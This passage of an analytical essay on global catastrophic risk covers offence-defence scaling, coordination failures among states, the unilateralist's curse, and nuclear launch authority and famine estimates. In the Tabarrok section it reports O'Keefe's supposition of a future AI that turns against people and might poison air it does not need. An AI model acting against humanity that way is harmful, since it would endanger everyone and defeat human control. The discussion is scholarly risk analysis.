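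Defences can have a long reach too. When one researcher finds a flaw in a program and reports it, the maker can fix it on every machine that accepts updates. Once one laboratory has designed a vaccine, others can make it from the same instructions. In these cases defenders, like attackers, need to succeed only once. But a defence helps in time only if it spreads faster than the harm. Someone still has to manufacture the vaccine, keep it cold and persuade people to take it, and many owners leave their computers unpatched for months. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed a programme for AI that aims to develop such defences faster.

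### When both sides invest more

Lynn-Jones's ratio of 3:1 rests on the unstated assumption that if $3 million is just enough to overcome $1 million, then $6 million is just enough to overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that this is often false. A wall along half a border is nearly worthless because the attacker can walk around it, so doubling the spending to complete the wall much more than doubles its value. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the Germans took advantage of the gap. If both sides had spent twice as much, France might have done better.

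Garfinkel and Dafoe model a conflict with a function F(A, D), the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. They hold the ratio of A to D fixed and let both grow. The conflict has *offensive scaling* if this growth helps the attacker and *defensive scaling* if it helps the defender. In the two cases they model in detail, growth helps the attacker at first and the defender later, which they call *OD-scaling*.

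Their first case is a ground invasion along a front with ten points where an attack could come. One unit is the largest force that can usefully fight at a single point. The attacker loses twice as much force as it destroys. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly, while the attacker concentrates its army as much as it can.

- With one unit on each side, the attacker sends everything to one point, meets a tenth of a unit there, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through.
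- With two units each, it attacks two points and gets 1.2 through.
- With four units each, it gets only 0.8 through.
- With five units each, it meets half a unit wherever it attacks, and nothing gets through.

The second case is a search for *zero days*, flaws in software that attackers can exploit because its makers and users don't know about them. If a system has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them at random while the defenders find and fix D, the expected number that only the attacker knows is

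A × (1 − D/N)

When both sides find the same number of flaws, this expression peaks where each has found half of them and falls to zero once the defenders have found them all. At low levels of effort, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so a defender's discovery rarely deprives an attacker of one. For this reason, the computer scientist Eric Rescorla argued that searching for flaws does defenders little good. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model supports his argument up to a point, but the number of flaws is limited, so defenders who keep searching can eventually find them all.

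Garfinkel and Dafoe count how many flaws the attacker has left. For an attack that could spread worldwide, one may be enough, and the chance of having at least one behaves very differently. When both sides find x of the N flaws, the attacker has nothing only if they found exactly the same ones. For a system with ten flaws, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows, on average | Chance of at least one |
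|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 99.2% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 7 | 2.1 | 99.2% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

The average number of flaws that attackers can exploit starts to fall once defenders have found half of all flaws, but the chance that attackers can exploit at least one barely falls until defenders have found almost all of them. Real systems have several layers of protection, so one flaw is often not enough, but the table shows how much harder defence is if a single successful attack can be catastrophic.

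Small groups are in a weaker position because their investment doesn't grow along with the defenders'. If defenders have fixed nine of ten flaws, a group that can find only one flaw has a 10 per cent chance of finding the one that is left. But if 20 such groups work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 88 per cent.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce OD-scaling:

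1. Where the defender has covered a point as fully as possible, an attack there achieves almost nothing.
2. With enough investment, the defender can cover every point that fully.
3. At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find a gap.
4. The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something significant if it succeeds anywhere.

The second condition is the most likely to fail. It probably fails for missiles fired at a ship, because interceptors packed densely enough to stop every missile would get in each other's way. If the defender fires one interceptor at each missile and interceptors hit 90 per cent of the time, one missile in ten gets through. Assuming every missile that gets through hits the ship, ten missiles produce one hit and 1,000 produce 100, so growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker. Defensive drones could coordinate, hover in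 place and attack one target after another, so enough of them might fill the air around whatever they are defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this is plausible but far from certain.

Software meets the second condition only if defenders find flaws faster than programmers add new ones. AI tools that search for flaws help both sides, but if the tools are similar, both sides would tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens for later work. If each pathogen needs its own vaccine, defenders would have to cover everything biologists could design, and meeting the second condition looks hopeless. Cleaning indoor air seems a more promising way to close the gaps, because it would work against many airborne germs at once, including ones nobody has thought of.

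### Has technology ever changed the balance much?

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that forecasts of a large shift in the balance have a poor record. The price of computing has fallen ten-million-fold since the 1970s, and anyone with a phone can now use more computing power than IBM had ever produced by then, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over. The share of people who die in war shows no long-run trend from 1400 to 2013, although armies went from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes. Sequencing a genome has also become vastly cheaper without any noticeable rise in biological attacks.

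Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers are also defenders. Invaders have to hold what they conquer, and hackers have to protect their own computers, so a technology that makes attack easier also makes them more vulnerable.

In a later essay, *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* (2024), Tabarrok compares fears about attack technologies with the old fear that the world would run out of oil. Forecasters saw rising oil prices as a disaster and forgot that people would switch to substitutes. Similarly, if $10,000 worth of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will buy any protection that costs less than the ships it would save. Defenders can afford to spend more when they have more to lose.

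This is a good argument against simple extrapolation, but it concerns how much harm gets through, and the balance also depends on how much defenders spend. Tabarrok reports that the US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4 per cent a year from 1980 to 2020, a nearly fivefold increase. He considers this in line with the growth of the economy and of the internet's share in it, so perhaps nothing got worse. But a steady rate of harm could also mean that attacks became cheaper and defenders spent more to keep up.

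The war deaths are weaker evidence. Cullen O'Keefe's *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024) objects that they do not measure the balance, which is normally a property of two particular opponents and not of the whole world. In theory, an offensive advantage could raise or lower deaths, since it may cause more wars, while a defensive advantage may make wars longer, as in the First World War. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, finds in a model of two states that an intermediate offensive advantage is worst, because the states need heavy armaments to deter each other and the wars that do break out are large. With a very strong offensive advantage, war is likely but tends to be quicker and smaller.

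Fearon's history supports the same conclusion. From 1648 to 1789, when defence dominated by his test, European wars were frequent, long and bloody. From 1815 to 1914, when a few battles could decide a war, wars were fewer and less destructive. He argues that a strong offence makes the outcome more extreme, so rulers have more to lose by going to war. After Napoleon, they risked losing the capital and the throne rather than a border fortress. If Fearon is right, the balance could change a great deal without any rise in war deaths.

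O'Keefe also sees a trend in the peaks of the same graph. No war before 1600 killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world, but several have in each century since. He suggests that weapons have become more destructive. One of his readers offered another explanation, which O'Keefe thought was a good point. A war in one place had become more likely to involve everyone. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 per cent of the population, but that was well under a tenth of one per cent of humanity, and other regions fought their wars at other times. The world wars drew in much of the planet at once. On this reading, alliances and empires largely caused the loss of locality.

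O'Keefe's main reply is that even if no advantage lasts, a temporary one has often been long enough for one society to conquer or destroy another, and the conquerors' later need for defences does not help their victims. He is thinking of a future AI that turns against people. He adds that such an AI might not need to defend itself against its own weapons, since it could, for example, poison air that it does not need to breathe.

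By Fearon's definitions, most of the conquests O'Keefe has in mind reflect a difference in power, not a change in the offence-defence balance. The conquerors would usually have won whichever side attacked. O'Keefe's point about survival still holds, but he and Tabarrok can both be right, because the general balance may change little while the gap in power between two opponents becomes fatal for one of them.

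We can learn little about small groups from either the war deaths or the conquests. States decide whether to fight wars, and they usually want to keep something afterwards. Most conquerors have had a state or an army behind them. Even Francisco Pizarro, who captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with only 168 men, needed thousands of local allies to conquer the empire, which an epidemic and a civil war had already weakened.

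Tabarrok's explanation also doesn't fit the people who worry Bostrom most very well. A person who releases a virus and doesn't mind dying of it has no territory or anything else to defend. Tabarrok's evidence from computing and biology is more relevant, since small groups can attack in both fields. But most computer criminals want money and need the internet to keep working so that victims can pay them. In biology, there have been so few known attempts that their failure is weak evidence of what a more skilful group could do.

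Adaptation is the better argument for optimism, and Tabarrok illustrates it with the protection of American presidents. Accurate rifles let an assassin fire from half a kilometre away, and the Secret Service responded with armoured cars and bulletproof glass, though it did so fully only after a rifleman killed John F. Kennedy in an open car in Dallas in 1963. The government survived and could protect the next president better. But defenders against an attack with worldwide reach would have to adapt before the first success, or after smaller attacks that failed to spread.

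## Coordination problems when everyone is affected by everyone

The fifth premise of the modern argument is also about coordination. A *coordination problem* arises when actors who each follow their own interest or judgement reach a result that is worse for all of them. Neighbours have always had such problems, but they usually share a court or a council, or are few enough to talk things over. When a government takes an action that affects the whole planet, more than four-fifths of the people affected had no part in choosing that government, because even India, the most populous country, has less than a fifth of the world's people. People outside the country also have no common court in which to stop the action.

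### From two neighbours to 200 states

An *externality* is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone who had no part in the decision. Suppose a dye works saves $60,000 a year by emptying its waste into a river, and the waste costs a fish farm downstream $100,000 a year. If the law protects the fish farm, a court can order the dye works to stop. If the law favours the dye works, the fish farm can pay it $80,000 a year to stop, which leaves each $20,000 better off. The dumping ends either way, because there are only two parties and a court will enforce their contract.

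Suppose there are 200 equal states, and each could end a harmful practice at a cost of $100 million a year. Each time one does, the world gains $400 million a year, split evenly, so every state gets $2 million. A state that acts alone pays $100 million for a benefit of $2 million, so none acts. If all 200 acted, each would pay $100 million and gain $400 million. Their inaction costs each state $300 million a year, even though each has correctly calculated what it would gain by acting alone. In economics, a *free rider* is someone who benefits from other people's efforts without contributing.

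In this example, a state would act alone only if it received more than a quarter of the worldwide benefit. Large states are more likely to meet this condition than small ones. Chen and Zeckhauser compared governments' pledges for the 2015 Paris climate conference and found that larger nations promised much more relative to their incomes.

Bargaining also gets harder as the number of parties grows. Two parties need one agreement, whereas 200 states form 19,900 pairs, each with its own disputes. If each state independently has a 99 per cent chance of accepting a treaty, the chance that all 200 accept is 13 per cent. Even if the treaty can go ahead without the last few states, each is still tempted to stay out, because a state that refuses while the other 199 act saves $98 million.

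In a presidential address to the American Economic Association, Nordhaus (2015) argued that no market or government can deal effectively with problems of this kind. He blamed what he called the Westphalian dilemma. Under principles of sovereignty traced to the 1648 Peace of Westphalia, no state has to join an agreement or stay in one against its will. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a mathematical study of how agreements form and break up, points out that a treaty needs every party's signature to form, but most treaties, including the Paris Agreement, let any party leave on its own. Requiring everyone's consent to leave would make sense only if something outside the agreement, such as a supranational court, could hold an unwilling party to it.

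The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that preceded the Paris Agreement, had trouble getting countries to join and stay. The United States never ratified it. Canada did, but according to Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, written shortly after the 2007 Bali climate conference, Canada was exceeding its emissions limit by more than 30 per cent and had no incentive under the treaty to comply. In 2011 Canada announced that it was leaving.

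### Sum of efforts, weakest link and best shot

Protection from a worldwide danger is a *public good*, meaning that nobody can be kept from enjoying it and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that other rules for combining contributions matter too, and that free riding is worse under some rules than others.

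Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the rules with a city under attack. If the city's safety depends on the strength of a single wall, every builder's work adds to it, and the rule is *sum of efforts*. If the enemy will climb over the lowest point, only the laziest builder's section counts, and the rule is *weakest link*. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, the rule is *best shot*.

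| Kind of public good | Amount the world gets | Dangers that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Greenhouse gases, damage to the ozone layer |
| Weakest link | the smallest x | A disease that every country must eradicate, leaks from laboratories |
| Best shot | the largest x | An asteroid on course for Earth, a disease without a vaccine |

Hirshleifer found that free riding does less damage under the weakest-link rule than under the sum of efforts, and more under best shot. When only the weakest link counts, anyone who does less than their share lowers their own protection and everyone else's, and nobody can make up the difference. Each person is therefore better off doing their share as long as the others do theirs. Under best shot, all effort except the greatest is wasted, so people are inclined to wait for someone else to act. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) report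 in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* that laboratory experiments strongly confirmed these predictions. Hirshleifer also thought that the weakest-link rule helps explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

This is encouraging only if everyone can contribute. Smallpox killed more than a million people a year when the campaign to eradicate it began, and rich countries also stood to gain because eradication would let them stop vaccinating. The campaign still depended on health workers isolating the last patient, in Somalia. The Somali government fell in 1991, and Resources doubts that the world could repeat the eradication under such conditions. Polio has survived in places like the border region between Afghanistan and Pakistan for reasons other than free-riding.

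As the number of states grows, the lowest effort among them tends to fall and the highest tends to rise. Suppose that each state's effort is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. With two states, the lower effort averages 33 and the higher 67. With 200 states, the lowest averages 0.5 and the highest 99.5, although the average effort is 50 in both cases. Having more states therefore makes it more likely that one of them finds a vaccine, but less likely that all of them keep their laboratories safe. Varian reaches a similar conclusion about computer systems whose operators differ in how burdensome they find effort.

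In *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) ran experiments in which groups had to reach a certain level of contributions without knowing exactly what it was. The uncertainty did the most harm to groups under the weakest-link rule, because nobody could compensate for a member who guessed low.

Best-shot problems are less hopeless than Hirshleifer's result suggests. Resources argues that if an asteroid were going to wipe out humanity in 25 years, a single country would find it worthwhile to pay for the whole defence, and the only real constraint would be technical. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbital period by about half an hour, for roughly $325 million. Waiting for others is a bigger problem when the threat is serious but no single country would benefit enough to justify paying the full cost, as may be true of a vaccine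 for a disease that hasn't yet appeared.

Many dangers involve more than one rule. Designing a vaccine depends on the best shot, making enough doses on the sum of efforts, and eradicating the disease on the weakest link. Restraint also follows the weakest-link rule. If any of 200 states can do something that affects the whole planet, the world is only as restrained as the least restrained state. Hirshleifer's encouraging result does not apply in that case, because the state that goes ahead may like the outcome.

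### The free driver

*A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) calls such an actor a *free driver*, meaning one that can impose a worldwide effect, whether or not others want it, so cheaply that cost is no obstacle. Weitzman's example is a country that cools the climate with reflective particles. Free riders leave the world with too little of something good but expensive, while a free driver gives it too much of something cheap that some people want and others don't.

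Suppose that five countries with equal populations would ideally like 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 units of such an effect. Each can add to it and none can remove it. They will end up with 10 units, because the fifth country keeps going after the others have stopped. The most extreme preference decides the outcome, however many people oppose it. (If countries could easily undo one another's work, there might be no settled outcome at all.)

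Weitzman measures how bad this is by giving each person a loss of λ for every unit above what they want and 1 − λ for every unit below. He suggests setting λ at 3/4, on the ground that too much is more dangerous than too little. For the five countries, counting one person in each, the total losses are:

| Level of the effect | Total loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 4.50 |
| 10, the free driver's choice | 25.50 |

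The best level is 1, and a complete ban would be nearly as good. Weitzman shows that voters can reach the best level under a lopsided voting rule, without anyone calculating it. Raising the level requires three-quarters of the vote, while lowering it requires only a quarter. A proposal to go from 0 to 1 gets 80 per cent and passes. From 1, a proposal to go to 2 gets 60 per cent and a proposal to return to 0 gets 20 per cent, so both fail.

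Weitzman's proof assumes that everyone suffers the same loss per unit, which he calls a very strong assumption. It would be false if an extra unit ruined one country's harvests but did little harm to another. He hopes that free driving may be easier to govern than free riding, because countries don't have to agree on how to split a large bill. But the fifth country would still have to accept 1 unit when it wants 10 and can afford them. Weitzman would have an international executive penalize it if it didn't comply. He notes that binding international votes have few precedents and concedes that his proposal is almost surely naive.

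### The unilateralist's curse

Someone may take a harmful action even when everyone wants the same outcome. In 1859 an Australian grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Their descendants stripped large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not, and it took only one person who thought it was a good idea.

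Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why such mistakes are to be expected. Let V be the true value of an action to everyone together. Each of N well-meaning actors estimates it as V + d, where d is a random error, as likely to be too high as too low. An actor goes ahead if the estimate is above zero, which happens when d is greater than −V. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x, then one actor holds back with probability F(−V). If the errors are independent, all N hold back with probability F(−V)^N, so

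chance that at least one acts = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose an action has a true value of −1, and actors' errors in estimating it are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An actor then goes ahead only after overestimating the value by more than one standard deviation. A single actor avoids this mistake with a probability of about 0.841, and so makes it about 16 per cent of the time. With five actors, the chance that at least one of them makes it is 1 − 0.841⁵, or 58 per cent, and with twenty it is 97 per cent.

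| True value | 1 actor | 5 actors | 20 actors | 200 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 11% | 37% | 99% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 24% |

None of these actors is selfish or biased. As their number grows, the average of their estimates gets closer to the true value of −1, but the highest estimate moves away from it. The highest estimate averages about +0.2 with five actors and +0.9 with twenty, and the actor who holds it is the one who acts. Something similar happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

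The formula depends on the size of the harm relative to the size of the errors, so a harm of −1,000 gives the same result as −1 if the errors are also a thousand times as large. People can be wildly wrong about things that have never happened, so a catastrophe's very large negative value is not enough to make the bottom row of the table reassuring.

Giving everyone a veto produces the opposite mistake, too little action. If an action has a true value of +1 and any one of five well-meaning actors can block it, there is again a 58 per cent chance that at least one of them will. The UN Security Council has five permanent members with a veto. Some of their vetoes presumably reflect national interests, but Bostrom and colleagues think others may reflect honest differences about the common good.

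### Lifting the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people who could act alone for the common good should become less ready to do so, enough that the group no longer acts too often. People who could block an action alone should likewise become less ready to block it.

The obvious way to coordinate is for the actors to share what they know before deciding. To do this they must find each other, which is easy for five governments and hard for a thousand laboratories. They must also be able to talk safely, which may not be possible if the disputed action is the release of information. They may still disagree after hearing all the same arguments.

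Actors who can't communicate can still correct for the unilateralist's curse by asking what it would mean if they were the only one willing to act. In an example where the true values of possible actions are spread evenly around zero, the best rule for four actors is to act only if their estimate is above 1, rather than whenever it is above 0. If the true value is −1, this cuts the chance that someone acts from 50 per cent to 9 per cent. If the true value is +1, the chance falls only from almost 100 per cent to 94 per cent. To set the right threshold, each actor must know roughly how many others there are and how wrong they tend to be, and must trust them to follow the same rule. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people reason this well in practice.

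*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online essay, is more hopeful about unilateralists' reasoning. In its example, several researchers each decide whether to publish a risky paper. A researcher's choice matters only if nobody else publishes. If the others publish whenever they think it wise, their silence means that they all think it unwise, and the researcher should defer to them. But if everyone reasons like this and keeps quiet, silence is no evidence of what they think, and each researcher's own impression is again the best guide. Researchers can avoid this circularity by publishing only some of the time.

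If any of 15 researchers can publish a paper that is as likely to be harmful as beneficial, and each judges it correctly 75 per cent of the time, then a researcher who thinks it beneficial should publish it only about 15 per cent of the time. The essay's formulas imply that under this rule a harmful paper would be published 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if all the researchers followed their own judgement. A beneficial paper would stay unpublished 18 per cent of the time. A majority vote among the same 15 people would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time, so consulting the others works much better than reasoning carefully alone.

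Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways that actors could defer to the group, whatever they privately believe, such as voting, obeying existing laws and customs, or, if they can't communicate, imagining how a vote would go. In theory, even letting the tallest person decide would help, because one person's errors are no more likely to be too high than too low. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers, and in February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California settled on guidelines.

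All of these need people to comply, and a vote also needs agreement on who can vote. If three countries have a capability and two favour using it, a vote among the three would approve its use even if most of the world objected. Countries that had given up the capability because they thought it dangerous would have no vote either. It is also not obvious that a country should have a vote if it intends to go ahead whatever the result.

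National law can stop a reckless laboratory or company, but it is a weak safeguard when an effect is worldwide, because the most optimistic government may allow what all the others forbid. The curse then applies to states instead of individuals. That reduces the number of actors to about 200, which the table suggests is still far too many.

### The case for acting alone

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history that showed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought they should stay secret, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would not have leaked them. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case against their own argument and concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks their contemporaries opposed. They reply that successes may be easier to remember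 than failures, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another online essay, takes the concession much further. It lists people whose unilateral acts did great good, including Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was false. Societies already discourage dissent in many ways, from loyalty and lost promotions to prison, and the essay regards a general principle of conformity as one more drag on progress. Some readers answered that technology is now different because its effects are more often global and irreversible, but another pointed out that people in every age have been able to claim that.

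The disagreement looks smaller when we consider how far a mistake would have spread. Ignaz Semmelweis, also on the essay's list, made doctors in a Vienna maternity ward wash their hands in 1847, against the medical opinion of the time. If he had been wrong, the doctors would have had sore hands, and other hospitals could have learned from the failure. Experiments like his risked little because their effects were local. Petrov's case is different again, because his independent judgement made a worldwide disaster less likely. There is better reason to let people refuse to take part in something irreversible than to let them start it, although refusing can do harm too.

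*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) accepts the mathematics of the curse but argues that society has mostly learned to cope with it. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule should pass it on despite some doubts, because later tests exist to catch the dangerous ones. Most entrepreneurs overrate their own ideas, but the market benefits from their trying. Armstrong also doubts that a single city would start a project with global consequences over everyone else's objections. He expects the curse to matter most for rare extreme risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where such protections are missing. The argument about shrinking distance concerns these same cases, so his objection narrows the scope of the curse but leaves it a serious problem for them.

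Sarah Constantin attacks the alternative. *Against Multilateralism*, her 2019 essay, argues that a rule requiring the consent of everyone affected is extremely expensive and inhibits action, good and bad alike. Modern trade and technology let strangers change one another's lives constantly, and she thinks that they could not survive such a rule. She recommends checks that fall mainly on harmful acts:

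- laws that punish defined harms;
- self-protection, which includes locks, cryptography and the freedom to leave;
- contracts that give people who act for others a share in the benefits they produce.

Constantin is right about the burden of requiring consent, and her alternatives work well for most technologies, but they work less well as a technology's effects spread further. Punishment requires a court with authority over the offender and survivors who can prosecute. People can leave a bad employer or a bad town, but they can't move away from effects that span the planet. Constantin accepts that a community may need to deliberate together about its basic rules, and such rules hardly exist for worldwide effects.

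### Incentives, errors and malice

A group can fail to prevent a worldwide harm for different reasons, and a remedy for one may be useless for another. In a failure of *incentive*, actors understand the harm but gain by going ahead, as in Bostrom's hypothetical cases of a safe first strike and more severe global warming. In a failure of *judgement*, they want to do good but are mistaken. In a case of *malice*, they want the harm.

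One can often tell whether a harm comes from incentives or from mistaken judgement by imagining that everyone knew the truth. Thomas Austin would probably have left his rabbits in England. The 200 states would continue their harmful practice, because each already knows the figures. More research will not change their behaviour, but changing what they gain or lose might. The 1987 agreement to cut CFCs made free riding less attractive by restricting CFC trade with countries that did not join.

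The race to build more powerful AI involves both conflicting incentives and judgements about rivals that may be mistaken. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models developers who fear a catastrophe and believe that their rivals are less careful than they are. The worse they think the catastrophe would be, the more reason they have to build the technology first, even if their own safety work is inadequate. Two rivals who each believe they are the more careful one can't both be right. Better evidence about each other's precautions might therefore help, though it would not if the race were purely a conflict of interest.

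Racing isn't inevitable, even for selfish states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that pausing becomes a state's best choice once the expected harm from a catastrophe outweighs the fear of losing to the rival. Suppose racing gains a state 10 units compared with pausing, but adds 15 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. The state should pause only if the catastrophe would do it more than about 67 units of harm. If it put the added risk at 1.5 points instead, that threshold would rise to about 667 units, so agreement about the danger matters even where interests conflict.

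Stopping someone who wants to kill as many people as possible takes measures such as restricting materials, detecting plots and preparing defences, since neither votes nor trade penalties would do it. Secrecy may also help, but it conflicts with sharing information, which is the remedy for honest error. Szilard faces the same conflict in Bostrom's "easy nukes" story.

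## Nuclear weapons and deliberate cooling of the climate

Nuclear war and deliberate cooling of the climate could each affect the whole planet, and so far only states could plausibly cause either. A large nuclear war might cause famine in countries that took no part in it. A fleet of aircraft spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere could cool every continent. Nuclear weapons require fissile material, which very few organizations can make. Cooling the climate requires money, suitable aircraft and years of work that others could easily observe, but no rare material.

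### One person's order

The nine nuclear-armed states had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2026). Some 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and 4,012 of those were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all Russian or American. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that the military stockpiles had grown by roughly 130 warheads in a year. The New START treaty, which had limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

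One order can launch hundreds of warheads, each of which can destroy a city, so the order is a better unit for measuring reach than the warhead. In the United States, only the president can give that order. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) puts the flight time of a missile from Russia at around 30 minutes, and of one from a submarine near the American coast at perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that a president who wanted to fire back before the missiles landed would have less than ten minutes to decide.

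Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, describes the procedure:

1. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Radars can pick up the missiles about ten minutes after launch.
2. Officers bring the president into a conference with whichever advisers they can reach. A military aide who is always nearby carries a book of prepared strikes.
3. The president chooses one and confirms his identity with a code from a card called the "biscuit".
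4. The command centre turns the choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which it can send within a minute.
5. Launch crews check the codes. Land-based missiles can leave two minutes after the order arrives, and submarine missiles after about 15. Nobody can recall them.

Neither Congress nor the military can overrule a US president's order to launch nuclear weapons, and refusal by individual officers might not stop it. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and the votes of two crews are enough to launch them, even if all six officers in the other three crews refuse.

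An unexpected order would meet more resistance. Robert Kehler, a former commander of US nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that he would have asked why the president was calling about nuclear weapons at all. Officers must refuse an illegal order, and Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon planner, said that "you can't just start a nuclear war because you feel like it". The Congressional Research Service, however, expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a modified order more often than to refusal. These checks also need time, so they are weakest during an apparent attack, when a president is most likely to be considering a launch. In 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent out a missile warning by mistake. The agency took 38 minutes to correct it by text message, longer than a missile from Russia would take to arrive. The military knew it had detected nothing, but a similar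 mistake during a war might be harder to dismiss.

Over time the United States has reduced the number of people who could start a nuclear war. The Secretary of War and the Army's chief of staff approved the directive to bomb Hiroshima, and President Truman took control of the weapons only afterwards. Knight-Boyle recounts that from 1957 to 1968, standing orders called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even if only one of them was responsible. The last known advance permission for a commander to use nuclear weapons ended in 1992. Submarine crews who had lost contact with their superiors kept the technical ability to launch until 1997. The number fell, contrary to the third premise of the modern argument, because the government owned all the weapons and decided that the risk of an unauthorized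 or mistaken launch outweighed the benefit of a faster response.

### Effects that nobody orders

The worst consequences of a nuclear strike might fall on people far from any of its targets. Castle Bravo, a 1954 American test that produced 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6, was a small example of this. Only the United States government had to consent to the test, but the error in its physics affected others within days. Japan was at peace with the United States and had no part in the test, yet the fallout hit Japanese fishermen, and Japanese markets then had to throw away contaminated tuna. Tens of millions of Japanese signed petitions against hydrogen bombs, and in 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million in compensation.

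Smoke would probably be the farthest-reaching effect of a nuclear war. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, explains that particles last much longer in the stratosphere than in the lower atmosphere, where rain and settling remove most of them within about a week. The stratosphere, which begins somewhere between 7 and 20 kilometres up, has almost no rain, and particles there last from one to several years. Soot can also rise on its own, because it is black and the sun warms it and the air around it. In early 2020, satellites tracked smoke from Australian bushfires as it rose this way from 14 to 30 kilometres. A thick enough layer of smoke would spread around the world, block sunlight and reduce or destroy harvests.

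In 2022 climate and food scientists used models of the climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would starve after wars of different sizes. Five of their scenarios were:

| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons used on cities | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 million tonnes | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
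| 27 million tonnes | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

All but the last are wars between India and Pakistan. The last is between Russia and the United States and its allies, and it would reduce the calories from the world's crops by about 90 per cent three to four years later. With 5 million tonnes of soot, the loss would average 7 per cent over the first five years, still larger than any drop since records began in 1961.

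The death tolls depend heavily on how people respond. The scientists assumed that countries would stop trading food, that people would eat half of the grain now fed to animals, and that each country would keep as many people as possible alive on a minimum ration while the rest starved. If the world shared its food evenly, everyone could eat normally after the smallest war. If people also wasted nothing and ate all the crops now used as animal feed, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. So in the smaller wars, most of the starvation would come from people failing to coordinate as well as from the cold. The assumption that trade would stop may be too pessimistic, but countries restricted exports of medical supplies in 2020, during a much milder emergency.

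The famine also decides whether a nuclear war would count as a catastrophe on Bostrom's definition. The study used the population of 2010, about 6.7 billion, so his threshold of 15 per cent would be a billion deaths. Even in the largest war, the weapons would directly kill about 5 per cent. (A war could still meet his other test, a deep and lasting fall in world GDP.)

### The dispute over soot

Everything in the table depends on how much soot would reach the stratosphere, and researchers' estimates of this differ by a factor of more than twenty. They disagree mostly about a war in which India and Pakistan drop 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs on each other. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares the work of two research groups and attributes their disagreement to different assumptions about the source of the soot and the kind of fire.

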